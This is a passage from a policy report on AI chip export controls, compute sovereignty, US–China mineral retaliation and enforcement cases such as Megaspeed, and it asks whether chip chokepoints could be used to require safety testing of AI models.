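The researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the total, so the American share of the sample could be anywhere from 48 to 84 per cent. The sample may also be skewed towards projects with a well-known American partner, because the researchers began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies. Their data ends in the third quarter of 2024, before several of the largest Gulf projects. Even so, the gap between 18 and 48 per cent is a good reason to weight data centres by size before deciding who has authority over a country's compute.

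### What "sovereign AI" purchases change

Governments worried about these dependencies can now buy products marketed as reducing them. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as AI sovereignty products. It finds that these products can increase domestic control over computing infrastructure, data and the running of models, though how much depends on the product.

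A "sovereign cloud" from an American company mainly changes where data is held and handled. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, such services store data within a territory, and some promise that staff based in the region will process it. Those staff need not be citizens of the region. The company is still American, so it remains under US jurisdiction through the nationality principle.

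A country can also change who owns the chips by having a domestic company buy them. *The Sovereign AI Stack*, by the newsletter writer Perera, reports that HUMAIN, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans to install several hundred thousand Nvidia processors over five years, beginning with 18,000 systems. If the United States then stopped further sales, Saudi Arabia would keep the chips it had received, but its share of world compute would shrink as in the calculation above. Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, is a less clear case of domestic ownership because the Emirati company G42 is developing it with OpenAI, Oracle and other foreign partners.

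The European Commission has tried to use its own purchasing to change who owns the cloud infrastructure it relies on. Perera reports that in April 2026 it awarded a €180 million sovereign-cloud contract to four groups of suppliers, which include the European companies OVHcloud, STACKIT and Scaleway. That is a tiny fraction of the $670 billion that the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates the largest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026.

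The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could have a larger effect. The Commission announced the plan in 2025 with the goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. That would put more compute on EU territory, but American companies could own much of it. *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) reports that 25 chief executives of European cloud companies asked in March 2026 for rules on ownership and "effective control", modelled on those of the European Defence Fund. Such rules would favour European owners but leave buyers with fewer suppliers during a shortage of memory and chips.

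| Purchase or policy | Location | Owner | Chip vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign cloud from a US company | Data stays in the region | Still American | Unchanged |
| HUMAIN's purchase from Nvidia | Saudi Arabia | Saudi | Still American |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | Emirati and foreign partners | Still American |
| EU sovereign-cloud contract | Little change | More European | Unchanged |
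| Cloud and AI Development Act | More capacity in the EU | More European only with ownership rules | Unchanged |

None of these measures replaces the American chip vendor. A government could buy from AMD as well as Nvidia, which would protect it if one company ran short but not if the US government restricted sales by both. A domestic vendor would probably still need TSMC. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. Such a country may reasonably keep buying American chips, provided it has worked out what it would lose if deliveries stopped.

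## Judging whether dependence can be turned into control

A country that supplies something others badly need may still be unable to use that dependence against them. Its government may have no legal power to stop the sales, or the buyers may have another supplier. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out when a government can exploit such a position. The term refers to a state using its control over central points in a global network to watch others or cut them off.

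### Watching and cutting off

Networks tend to develop central points without anyone planning them. A newcomer gains most by connecting where many others are already connected, so a few hubs end up with most of the traffic. SWIFT, for example, is a cooperative based near Brussels that carries the messages banks use to arrange payments. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a New York competitor. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

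A government with power over a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funds. A government may also be able to deny others use of the hub, which is the chokepoint effect. In 2012 the EU made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, with strong encouragement from the US government.

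To do either, a government needs physical or legal authority over the hub and institutions able to use it. SWIFT is on EU territory, but the EU had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and could act only when every member state agreed. The United States could watch much of the internet's traffic through its intelligence agencies, but no US agency could order internet companies to cut another country off. The United States could therefore cut countries off in finance but not online, which is good evidence that institutions matter separately from size.

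Farrell and Newman offer these two histories as a test of whether their theory is plausible, and mention manufacturing supply chains only briefly. Chips differ from payments in an important way. A bank that loses SWIFT loses the service at once, whereas a data centre keeps the chips it has already bought. The theory also has limits that Farrell and Newman point out themselves. Oil has so many sellers that no state controls a point every buyer must use, and states that fear a cut-off may build their own alternatives. For hardware, then, an analyst needs to ask about substitutes and retaliation as well:

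1. Is there a central point, meaning one supplier, or a few that would act together, that buyers cannot avoid?
2. Does the government have legal authority over that supplier, and does any other government have it too?
3. Does the government have institutions that can use this authority, such as a licensing office with enough staff to catch evasion?
4. How soon could the target find or build a substitute, and how long would its stocks last?
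5. What could the target withhold in return?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the government has no control. The answers to the other two determine how long its control would last and what the government would lose by using it.

### The US controls of October 2022

The United States had a gap in its legal authority over AI chips. Nvidia is American, but TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan, so they could reach China without crossing the US border. A Chinese company could also order a chip of its own design from TSMC. BIS, the US export-control office, closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some foreign-made goods because of the technology used to make them. BIS had already used a version of the rule against Huawei.

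BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added a version for advanced chips. An exporter in Taiwan would apply it as follows:

1. Check the product. The rule covers chips that meet or exceed the performance limits on BIS's control list, and computers that contain them.
2. Check how the factory made it. The rule applies if the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, such as a design program. It also applies if a major part of the factory, such as an etching machine, is itself the product of US technology.
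3. Check the destination. The rule applies if the exporter knows that the chip is going to China, or into a product that is.
4. If the chip meets all three tests, apply to BIS for a licence, even if neither the seller nor the buyer is American. BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse.

The second step excludes hardly any advanced chips, because American companies dominate design software and several kinds of chipmaking machine. BIS wrote similar versions of the rule for supercomputers in China and for 28 Chinese organisations, including the National University of Defense Technology. It explained that companies make many supercomputer parts outside the United States with American technology, so conventional controls would do little. Licensing also lets BIS monitor the trade, because each application has to name the buyer and the intended use. BIS expected the new chip controls to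 bring in about 1,600 more applications a year.

BIS had less control over chipmaking machines than over chips. It stopped American companies from selling China 11 types of equipment used only for advanced chips. But according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access*, the foreign direct product measures applied to chips, not to the machines that make them, so companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could keep selling theirs to China.

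*Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains why U.S. export controls could have failed without Dutch and Japanese cooperation. Dutch and Japanese companies had over 99 per cent of the market for the main lithography machines in 2019, so only their governments could keep the best ones from China. These companies could also have learned to make the equipment that American firms had stopped selling. CSIS estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace that equipment alone, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Neither country's firms had previously found it worth spending billions of dollars to compete with the Americans, but a large Chinese market with no American sellers might have made it worthwhile.

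The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached a deal in January 2023, and Japan and the Netherlands announced their planned export controls two months later, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. Japan planned to require licences for 23 types of equipment. The Netherlands had already stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019, and in June 2023 it added controls on other advanced equipment.

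Both governments relied on laws they already had, but CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* finds that no US ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Most allies base their controls on lists agreed among many countries, and adding an item to one of these, the Wassenaar list, can take up to three years. The United States could widen its rule alone. In December 2024 it claimed authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment containing any US-origin chip, and CSIS thinks the definition of such a chip is broad enough to cover effectively every chip on earth. But the United States exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, so it still relied on their cooperation.

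The Dutch and Japanese governments could have blocked an important part of American policy by refusing to cooperate. This is the strongest degree of participation, but it applied to sales to China, not to the safety of any model.

### China's minerals and the truce

China's strongest chokepoint is in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Several go into powerful magnets, including those that position wafers inside chipmaking machines. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 per cent. The refineries are on Chinese territory, so the government has clear authority over them. It has also built the institutions to use that authority. CSIS counts at least five laws since 2020 that strengthen China's economic security powers,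 and some of these powers closely copy American ones.

China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, during a dispute over US tariffs. In September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on listed organisations to companies at least half owned by them. China widened its own controls in October. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes this as a dramatic expansion that also covered certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Part of it resembled the foreign direct product rule, in that companies abroad would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value.

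Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), a law firm's note to exporters, describes the central exchange, in which the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its rare-earth restrictions, each for one year. China's suspension covered the October expansion, but the licence requirement of April 2025 stayed in place.

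Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to extend the truce briefly, until 10 January 2027. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) carried out the US side of the agreement on 9 November by extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. China extended its suspension of rare-earth controls the same day. It also continued to suspend a ban on exporting goods with military uses to 16 US organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

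A separate Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Exporters still need licences, and China forbids sales to the US military. By 26 November negotiators had not agreed on a longer suspension, and Washington had just announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

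The truce is fairly strong evidence that retaliation can limit the use of a chokepoint. Within weeks of China's response, the United States set aside a control that it had justified on national security grounds. But the deal also covered tariffs and soybeans, so nobody can tell how much China's mineral controls achieved alone. It is also uncertain how fully China has complied. In early November, the US Treasury Secretary urged China to implement its commitments "fully and immediately". Officials can use a licensing system to slow shipments without announcing a ban, which makes a broken promise hard to prove.

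China may lose leverage by using it. Other countries have rare-earth ore, and every threat gives them another reason to pay for refineries that would otherwise lose money. Until those refineries open, each side can hurt the other, and both have so far preferred to renew the truce. The suspended measures concern trade in minerals and technology and do not affect how carefully developers in either country test their models.

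### Taiwan's silicon shield

TSMC makes Taiwan the most obvious central point in the supply chain for AI chips. The "silicon shield" argument, which the journalist Craig Addison popularised in a 2001 book, holds that this position protects the island from a Chinese attack. A war would probably halt TSMC's factories, because even undamaged ones need steady supplies of foreign parts, chemicals and technical support. China would lose chips its own industries use, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan.

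The absence of war is weak evidence for the argument, because an invasion across the Taiwan Strait would be difficult and could bring in the US military whatever TSMC made. American export controls also undermine part of the shield, because the fewer advanced chips China can buy from TSMC, the less it would lose if production stopped. TSMC's new factories in Arizona and Japan reduce what other countries would lose, though most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan.

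The shield, if it works, works because other countries fear losing the chips. To set terms, Taiwan would have to threaten to withhold them, and it is in a much weaker position to do that. It has legal authority over TSMC's factories, but the United States also has a say over their output through the foreign direct product rule. American and Dutch companies supply machines that TSMC cannot replace. The largest customers for advanced chips are American, and the United States is also Taiwan's main supplier of weapons, so a threat to cut off Nvidia would endanger the protection that the chips are supposed to attract.

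Taiwan has mostly followed American policy toward China. It said it would support enforcement of the 2022 rule, and in June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers. It has more freedom to act against countries that cannot easily retaliate. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which was trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of Pretoria. It suspended the restrictions two days later to allow talks.

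If Taiwan demanded safety tests from everyone who trains models on TSMC's chips, the demand would apply mainly to American companies. Taiwan's control of production might persuade the US government to listen, but Taiwan would have great difficulty enforcing a refusal to supply chips.

### Whether denial lasts

The 2022 US controls aimed to stop Chinese companies from making processors of the 16-nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers are newer), but they did not succeed. SMIC was already mass-producing 14-nanometre chips that year, and in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor.

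The controls seem to have had more effect on quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output, measured in computing power, is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, which suggests that China is still far from replacing American accelerators. Huawei's earlier output overstates what Chinese factories could produce, because the company obtained processors from TSMC through an intermediary until TSMC stopped the shipments in 2024.

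To match Nvidia's output in five years, Huawei would have to increase its own almost fivefold every year. This assumes that Huawei starts at 4 per cent of Nvidia's output and that Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for all AI chips sold. The ratio between the two companies' output would have to rise 25-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year (25^(1/5) ≈ 1.9), so Huawei's output would have to grow about 4.8-fold a year (2.5 × 1.9 ≈ 4.8). Slower growth would be enough if Nvidia's growth slowed, or if Chinese developers found ways to do the same work with less compute.

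The Chinese developer DeepSeek is often cited as proof that the controls failed. According to CSIS, it reportedly trained a leading May 2024 model on A100 chips stockpiled before the controls began. It trained its later R1 model on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits by slowing the connections between chips. BIS concluded that chips of this kind were "nearly comparable" to the restricted ones for training, and restricted them too in October 2023.

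DeepSeek's models show that stockpiles and badly chosen limits can delay the effect of export controls. The models are poor evidence of what a developer could do with Chinese chips alone.

Chinese companies have also obtained American chips since the limits tightened. Jefferies, an investment bank cited by Business Today, estimates that China may have received up to 240,000 diverted Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents is higher, but the gap is smaller than it looks because one newer chip can count as several H100s. Other Chinese companies rent chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that the Singapore company Megaspeed has been renting about 86,000 processors to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, possibly in data centres outside mainland China. BIS (2026) presented its November remote-access rule as a way to stop customers from getting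 round the controls like this.

Domestic chipmaking tools would give China a more lasting substitute, and in 2024 its government set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Business Today also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that China's market for chipmaking equipment was worth $49 billion in 2025. That estimate covers the whole market, so it does not show how much domestic suppliers such as Naura and AMEC have taken from foreign companies. Lithography tools are probably the hardest to replace. In early 2023, CSIS put China's leading lithography company more than fifteen years behind its Dutch and Japanese competitors.

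### Slowing China or speeding up its replacements

Supporters of the controls can point out that China produces few accelerators and lacks EUV machines. Critics reply that the controls give China's toolmakers the customers they need. A Chinese factory that can buy from Applied Materials in California has little reason to try an unproven machine from Naura. Once the controls block that purchase, the factory has to work with Naura's engineers, who learn from each fault and improve the next machine. American toolmakers meanwhile lose revenue that would have paid for research.

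An earlier case supports the critics. In 2018 the United States barred the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE from buying American parts, though it soon reversed the decision. Farrell and Newman think the ban led China's government to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. But China had set up its first national chip fund in 2014, so it already wanted to replace foreign suppliers. Nobody can observe how much it would have spent on replacing them without the controls.

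The two readings are compatible, because a control can reduce the number of chips China has this year and increase the number it makes in ten years. So far there is better evidence that controls slow China down, at least in advanced AI chips. The most useful evidence on whether China is replacing American technology would be the share of Chinese tools in its most advanced factories and the proportion of working chips those factories get from each wafer. A rise in both would mean that the American chokepoint was weakening. The United States benefits from a chokepoint only if it uses it, but each use gives China a reason to end its dependence.

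### What delay can do for safety

BIS justified the 2022 controls by citing China's military modernisation, weapons programmes and surveillance, and did not ask anyone to test a model. When BIS refuses a licence, a Chinese developer has less compute but no new reason to be careful, and American developers carry on as before. A developer short of chips might cut back on testing, which also uses compute.

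Delay could still make AI safer if the countries or companies in the lead used the time well. A developer two years ahead of its rivals could spend six months on extra tests and stay ahead, whereas one with a three-month lead could not. But the controls do not require anyone to use a lead this way. An American developer's closest rivals may also be other American developers, which a chip ban on China does not slow down.

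A government might get more safety from a chokepoint by supplying chips with conditions attached than by refusing to supply them. A buyer that skipped a test or turned an inspector away could lose its supply, a threat that has no force against a developer that has already been cut off. The United States would have to accept that a rival gained some compute, and China would have to believe that the supply would continue if it complied. Both would need a way to check what the chips were doing.

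## Reading the rules on who may buy or rent AI chips

The United States already attaches conditions to sales of AI chips, and those conditions could include safety tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the conditions in long amendments to the Export Administration Regulations, full of codes and cross-references. Most of the detail covers the item, its destination, the end user, the end use and how BIS will review a licence application.

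### Five questions to ask of a chip rule

BIS assigns codes to controlled goods, and most AI chips for data centres have the code 3A090. Whether a chip falls under that code depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800.

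BIS also sorts destinations into groups. The most important for chips is D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to TechCrunch, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS treats Macau in much the same way.

BIS classifies an end user by where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. This became ambiguous when BIS abandoned a broader rule in 2025 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). In May 2026, BIS confirmed that such subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023, wherever they were located (Tolomia, 2026).

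The end use is what the buyer will do with the chips. BIS may license a chip for a bank's servers and refuse the same chip for weapons design.

The review policy indicates how likely BIS is to grant a licence. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless it finds a reason to grant it, which in practice is close to a ban. Case-by-case review falls between the two.

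If a rule includes any safety duties, they are among the conditions a licence holder must meet. A condition that makes developers test models or report incidents is a safety duty. Conditions about locks, guards and customer checks are mostly meant to keep chips away from the wrong buyer.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last full week, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes two main changes: revised controls on advanced chips and a new control on the weights of certain advanced models.

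The chip controls applied worldwide but divided countries into three groups. Companies in 18 allied and partner countries could buy chips under a licence exception, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. Licence applications for countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. Every other country, including India, Brazil, Singapore, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

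Large companies could get around the caps. A company from the United States or an allied country could apply to become a "universal validated end user" and, if approved, build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group. Chips shipped under this status did not count towards the host country's cap (Mayer Brown, 2025). Companies elsewhere could apply for a national version of this status, but it had its own TPP limits (Faegre Drinker, 2025). A country in the middle group could therefore host far more than 50,000 chips if American companies owned most of them.

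Both kinds of company had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff, which were meant to prevent theft and diversion. The control on model weights was more relevant to safety, since a thief who copies a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose weights the developer kept private. But a developer could have complied without testing for dangerous capabilities.

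Nobody knows how the caps would have worked, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Companies were due to comply with most of it by 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

### The H200 rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to China. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. Five weeks later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

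The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, bound for users in China or Macau. Military users, weapons programmes and companies on US blacklists remain excluded. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places.

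The half-share cap on shipments to China allows more than it might seem to, because BIS measures it from the date when US customers first received the product. If those customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. Epoch AI counts each H200 as one H100 equivalent, so such a sale would be about three quarters of the 660,000 H100 equivalents that it estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

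The rule requires independent testing of the chips but not of the models trained on them, so a Chinese developer could meet every condition and release a model without testing it. Before each shipment leaves, an American laboratory with no stake in the sale checks a sample to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. The only conditions on models apply to buyers who rent out the chips. These buyers may not pass weights trained on the chips to users they have not disclosed, unless BIS agrees, and they may not give military users access to the resulting models.

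Under the rule, a Chinese company's chance of getting a licence also depends on where it puts the chips. BIS may license H200s for the company's data centre in Beijing, but keeps the presumption of denial for its data centre in Malaysia. The change applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China would have to enter the United States first. They could then incur the 25 per cent tariff on advanced AI chips that Pillsbury, another law firm, describes.

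BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year. But licences are a poor measure of supply, so estimates of China's compute should count deliveries instead. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had earned nothing from the small amounts of H200s the US government had approved for Chinese customers, and that it did not know whether China would let them in.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

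The H200 rule placed few restrictions on customers who used chips remotely, unless the chips were in China. BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 19 November 2026 to close that gap, according to its notice. In a hypothetical example of how the rule works, a Singapore company wants to install 2,000 H100s in Malaysia and rent 800 of them to a Chinese game studio that is training a chatbot.

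1. The item is an H100, which is on the control list.
2. The destination is Malaysia, so the exporter needs a licence. The same now applies to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.
3. The end user is a Singapore company. If it had an American parent, the exporter would not need the licence for Malaysia, provided that it reported each month who had received which chips, and how many.
4. The end use creates a separate licence requirement. The studio would have remote access to about 12.6 million TPP (800 × 15,800), and the limit for companies from D:5 countries or Macau is 12 million. This limit applies to data centres in any country, and an American parent makes no difference.
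5. BIS would review the application case by case.

The operator could not avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two sites that work as one, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Putting an intermediary between the studio and the chips would not help either, because the rule also covers a customer from another country who trains or supplies models for a Chinese company. If the studio wanted the chips only to recommend games to players, the exporter would not need a licence under the data-centre control after reporting this use to BIS. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

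The rule can also cover chips already in place. According to National Law Review, an operator who later starts renting above the limit needs BIS's authorisation, even if the original sale was legal. Operators who were already renting above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

BIS also broadly interpreted an older control on shipments "for an entity" from a D:5 country. Holland & Knight report that BIS now says this control has always applied when such a company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its compute. On this reading, the older control covers a Chinese company that rents 300 of a site's 500 H100s, though that is far below the new limit of 12 million TPP. A company that rents 1,000 of a site's 10,000 H100s isn't the main user, but it exceeds the new limit. Together, the two controls cover all but a few large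 rentals. Companies may well contest the agency's claim that the older control has always applied this way, given BIS's earlier advice on cloud services.

BIS eased its controls on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, and the new rule keeps those terms. Exporters need licences for most shipments there, but Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS presumes it will approve applications and that certain pre-approved companies don't need a licence. BIS also presumes approval for country groups D:1 and D:4, which it lists because of concerns about national security and missile technology. It offers only case-by-case review for Singapore, which is in neither group.

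The rule also tightens controls on who may have chips made. Huawei had obtained processors from TSMC through an intermediary, so BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that certain advanced processors were controlled AI chips. A later Federal Register notice describes three ways to overcome the presumption, including one for designers that BIS had approved by name. The November rule narrows these routes. It also requires foundries and packaging companies to have a licence to ship an AI chip to any destination if BIS has neither approved nor authorised its designer. Only designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries can count as authorised. Holland & Knight notes that Israel is not among them, so Israeli designers without individual approval face immediate disruption.

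Finally, the rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country caps and control on model weights, but keeps the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

Like the other two rules, the November rule requires no model tests or incident reports. The table compares all three.

| Question | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | H200 rule, January 2026 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
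|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Advanced AI chips; weights of the largest closed models | Chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s | Advanced AI chips |
| Destination | All countries, in three groups | China and Macau | Data centres worldwide; five named countries; United Arab Emirates |
| End user | Treatment depends on headquarters | No military or blacklisted users | Companies from D:5 countries or Macau; US-owned buyers exempt in the five countries |
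| End use | Extra approval for large data centres | Civilian only | More than 12 million TPP of remote access |
| Review policy | Approval up to the cap; denial for embargoed countries | Case by case | Case by case; presumed approval for the Emirates |
| Duties | Security of sites and weights | Chip tests, customer checks, limits on sharing weights | Customer checks, shipment reports |
| Model tests or incident reports | No | No | No |

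### What 12 million TPP can train

The limit on remote access equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,800). At 16-bit precision each performs at most 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Suppose they manage 40 per cent of that rate for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

760 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A customer with 760 H100s, just below the limit, could do about an eighth of that training in 100 days and would need more than two years to finish it. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve the time. The Colossus 2 site in Memphis has about 1,400 times that customer's capacity, so nobody could train a 2026 frontier model from scratch within the limit in any useful time.

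A customer could still use 760 chips to refine a model that somebody else has trained, or to run one for many users. The limit applies to the number of chips available at any one time, so BIS treats a company that rents 800 for a week as over the limit and one that rents 700 for three years as under it, even though the second could do over a hundred times as much computation. Under the wording the law firms describe, a customer might also be able to rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, though training a single model across them would be slow.

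Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. At the rate above, 760 H100s would take over a year to reach that threshold. The EU threshold applies to any developer that puts its model on the European market, including an American one, whereas the American limit depends on where the customer's parent company is based. Under the American limit, a Chinese company may need a licence to rent 800 H100s to train a small translation model, while an American company can rent a hundred thousand for a frontier model without a licence or a test.

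### Megaspeed and the difficulty of enforcement

Licences affect only declared trade. The wide range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate suggests that the authorities can see little of the undeclared trade. Remote rental is even harder to measure, because the chips never cross the Chinese border and customs records do not show who uses them.

The best-documented case is Megaspeed. The Institute for Progress thinks it has rented about 86,000 processors to Chinese customers. If each had at least the power of an H100, that would be over a hundred times the new limit. Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud company. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that within about a year Megaspeed had committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips. It sent them to data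 centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. According to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, serving Chinese customers from there was not necessarily illegal, but it could have been if Megaspeed had shipped the chips on behalf of a Chinese company.

A BIS official visited one of the Malaysian data centres in September 2024. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, which also draws on the New York Times, reports that US officials were worried to find Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, because the company could move it after the inspection. The officials suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. An inspector can count the chips on the day of the visit, but needs other evidence to know where they go next or who is using them.

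US officials then took more than two years to blacklist the company. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list the following month. On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, did not say that any had occurred. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

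Politics strongly influenced the timing. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that lawmakers and the Treasury Secretary had criticised the delay, after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. These were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. To avoid raising tensions with Beijing, the United States had held back from listing more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. Enforcement thus depends partly on the same truce that suspended the Affiliates Rule. A listing also blocks only new supplies and does not recover chips already sold, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier.

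### Selling American AI abroad

The US government is also trying to increase exports of AI technology. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, directing the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The companies must still comply with export controls.

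The order requires the packages to include measures to protect AI models and systems, but it doesn't require an independent test of what the models can do. A package could deepen a buyer's dependence, since it may tie the applications to an American model as well as American chips. But a government about to spend billions of dollars has some bargaining power. It could demand access to test results in the contract, or require the supplier to report serious incidents to its regulator. An American company might agree in order to win the sale, even though no US rule requires it to.

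### What other governments can do about the rules

The November rule gives the five named countries a reason to help enforce American policy. When BIS considers an application, it will look at how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the Commerce Department will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. A country could get easier access to chips by tracking where they go, but the rule offers no such reward for testing models.

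Malaysia has responded by cooperating while asking for details. Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially told it what the rule required. A week later, Malaysia's second finance minister said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The article cites CIMB Bank's worst-case estimate that the restrictions could reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points if data centres lose six months of operation and companies postpone a quarter of current construction.

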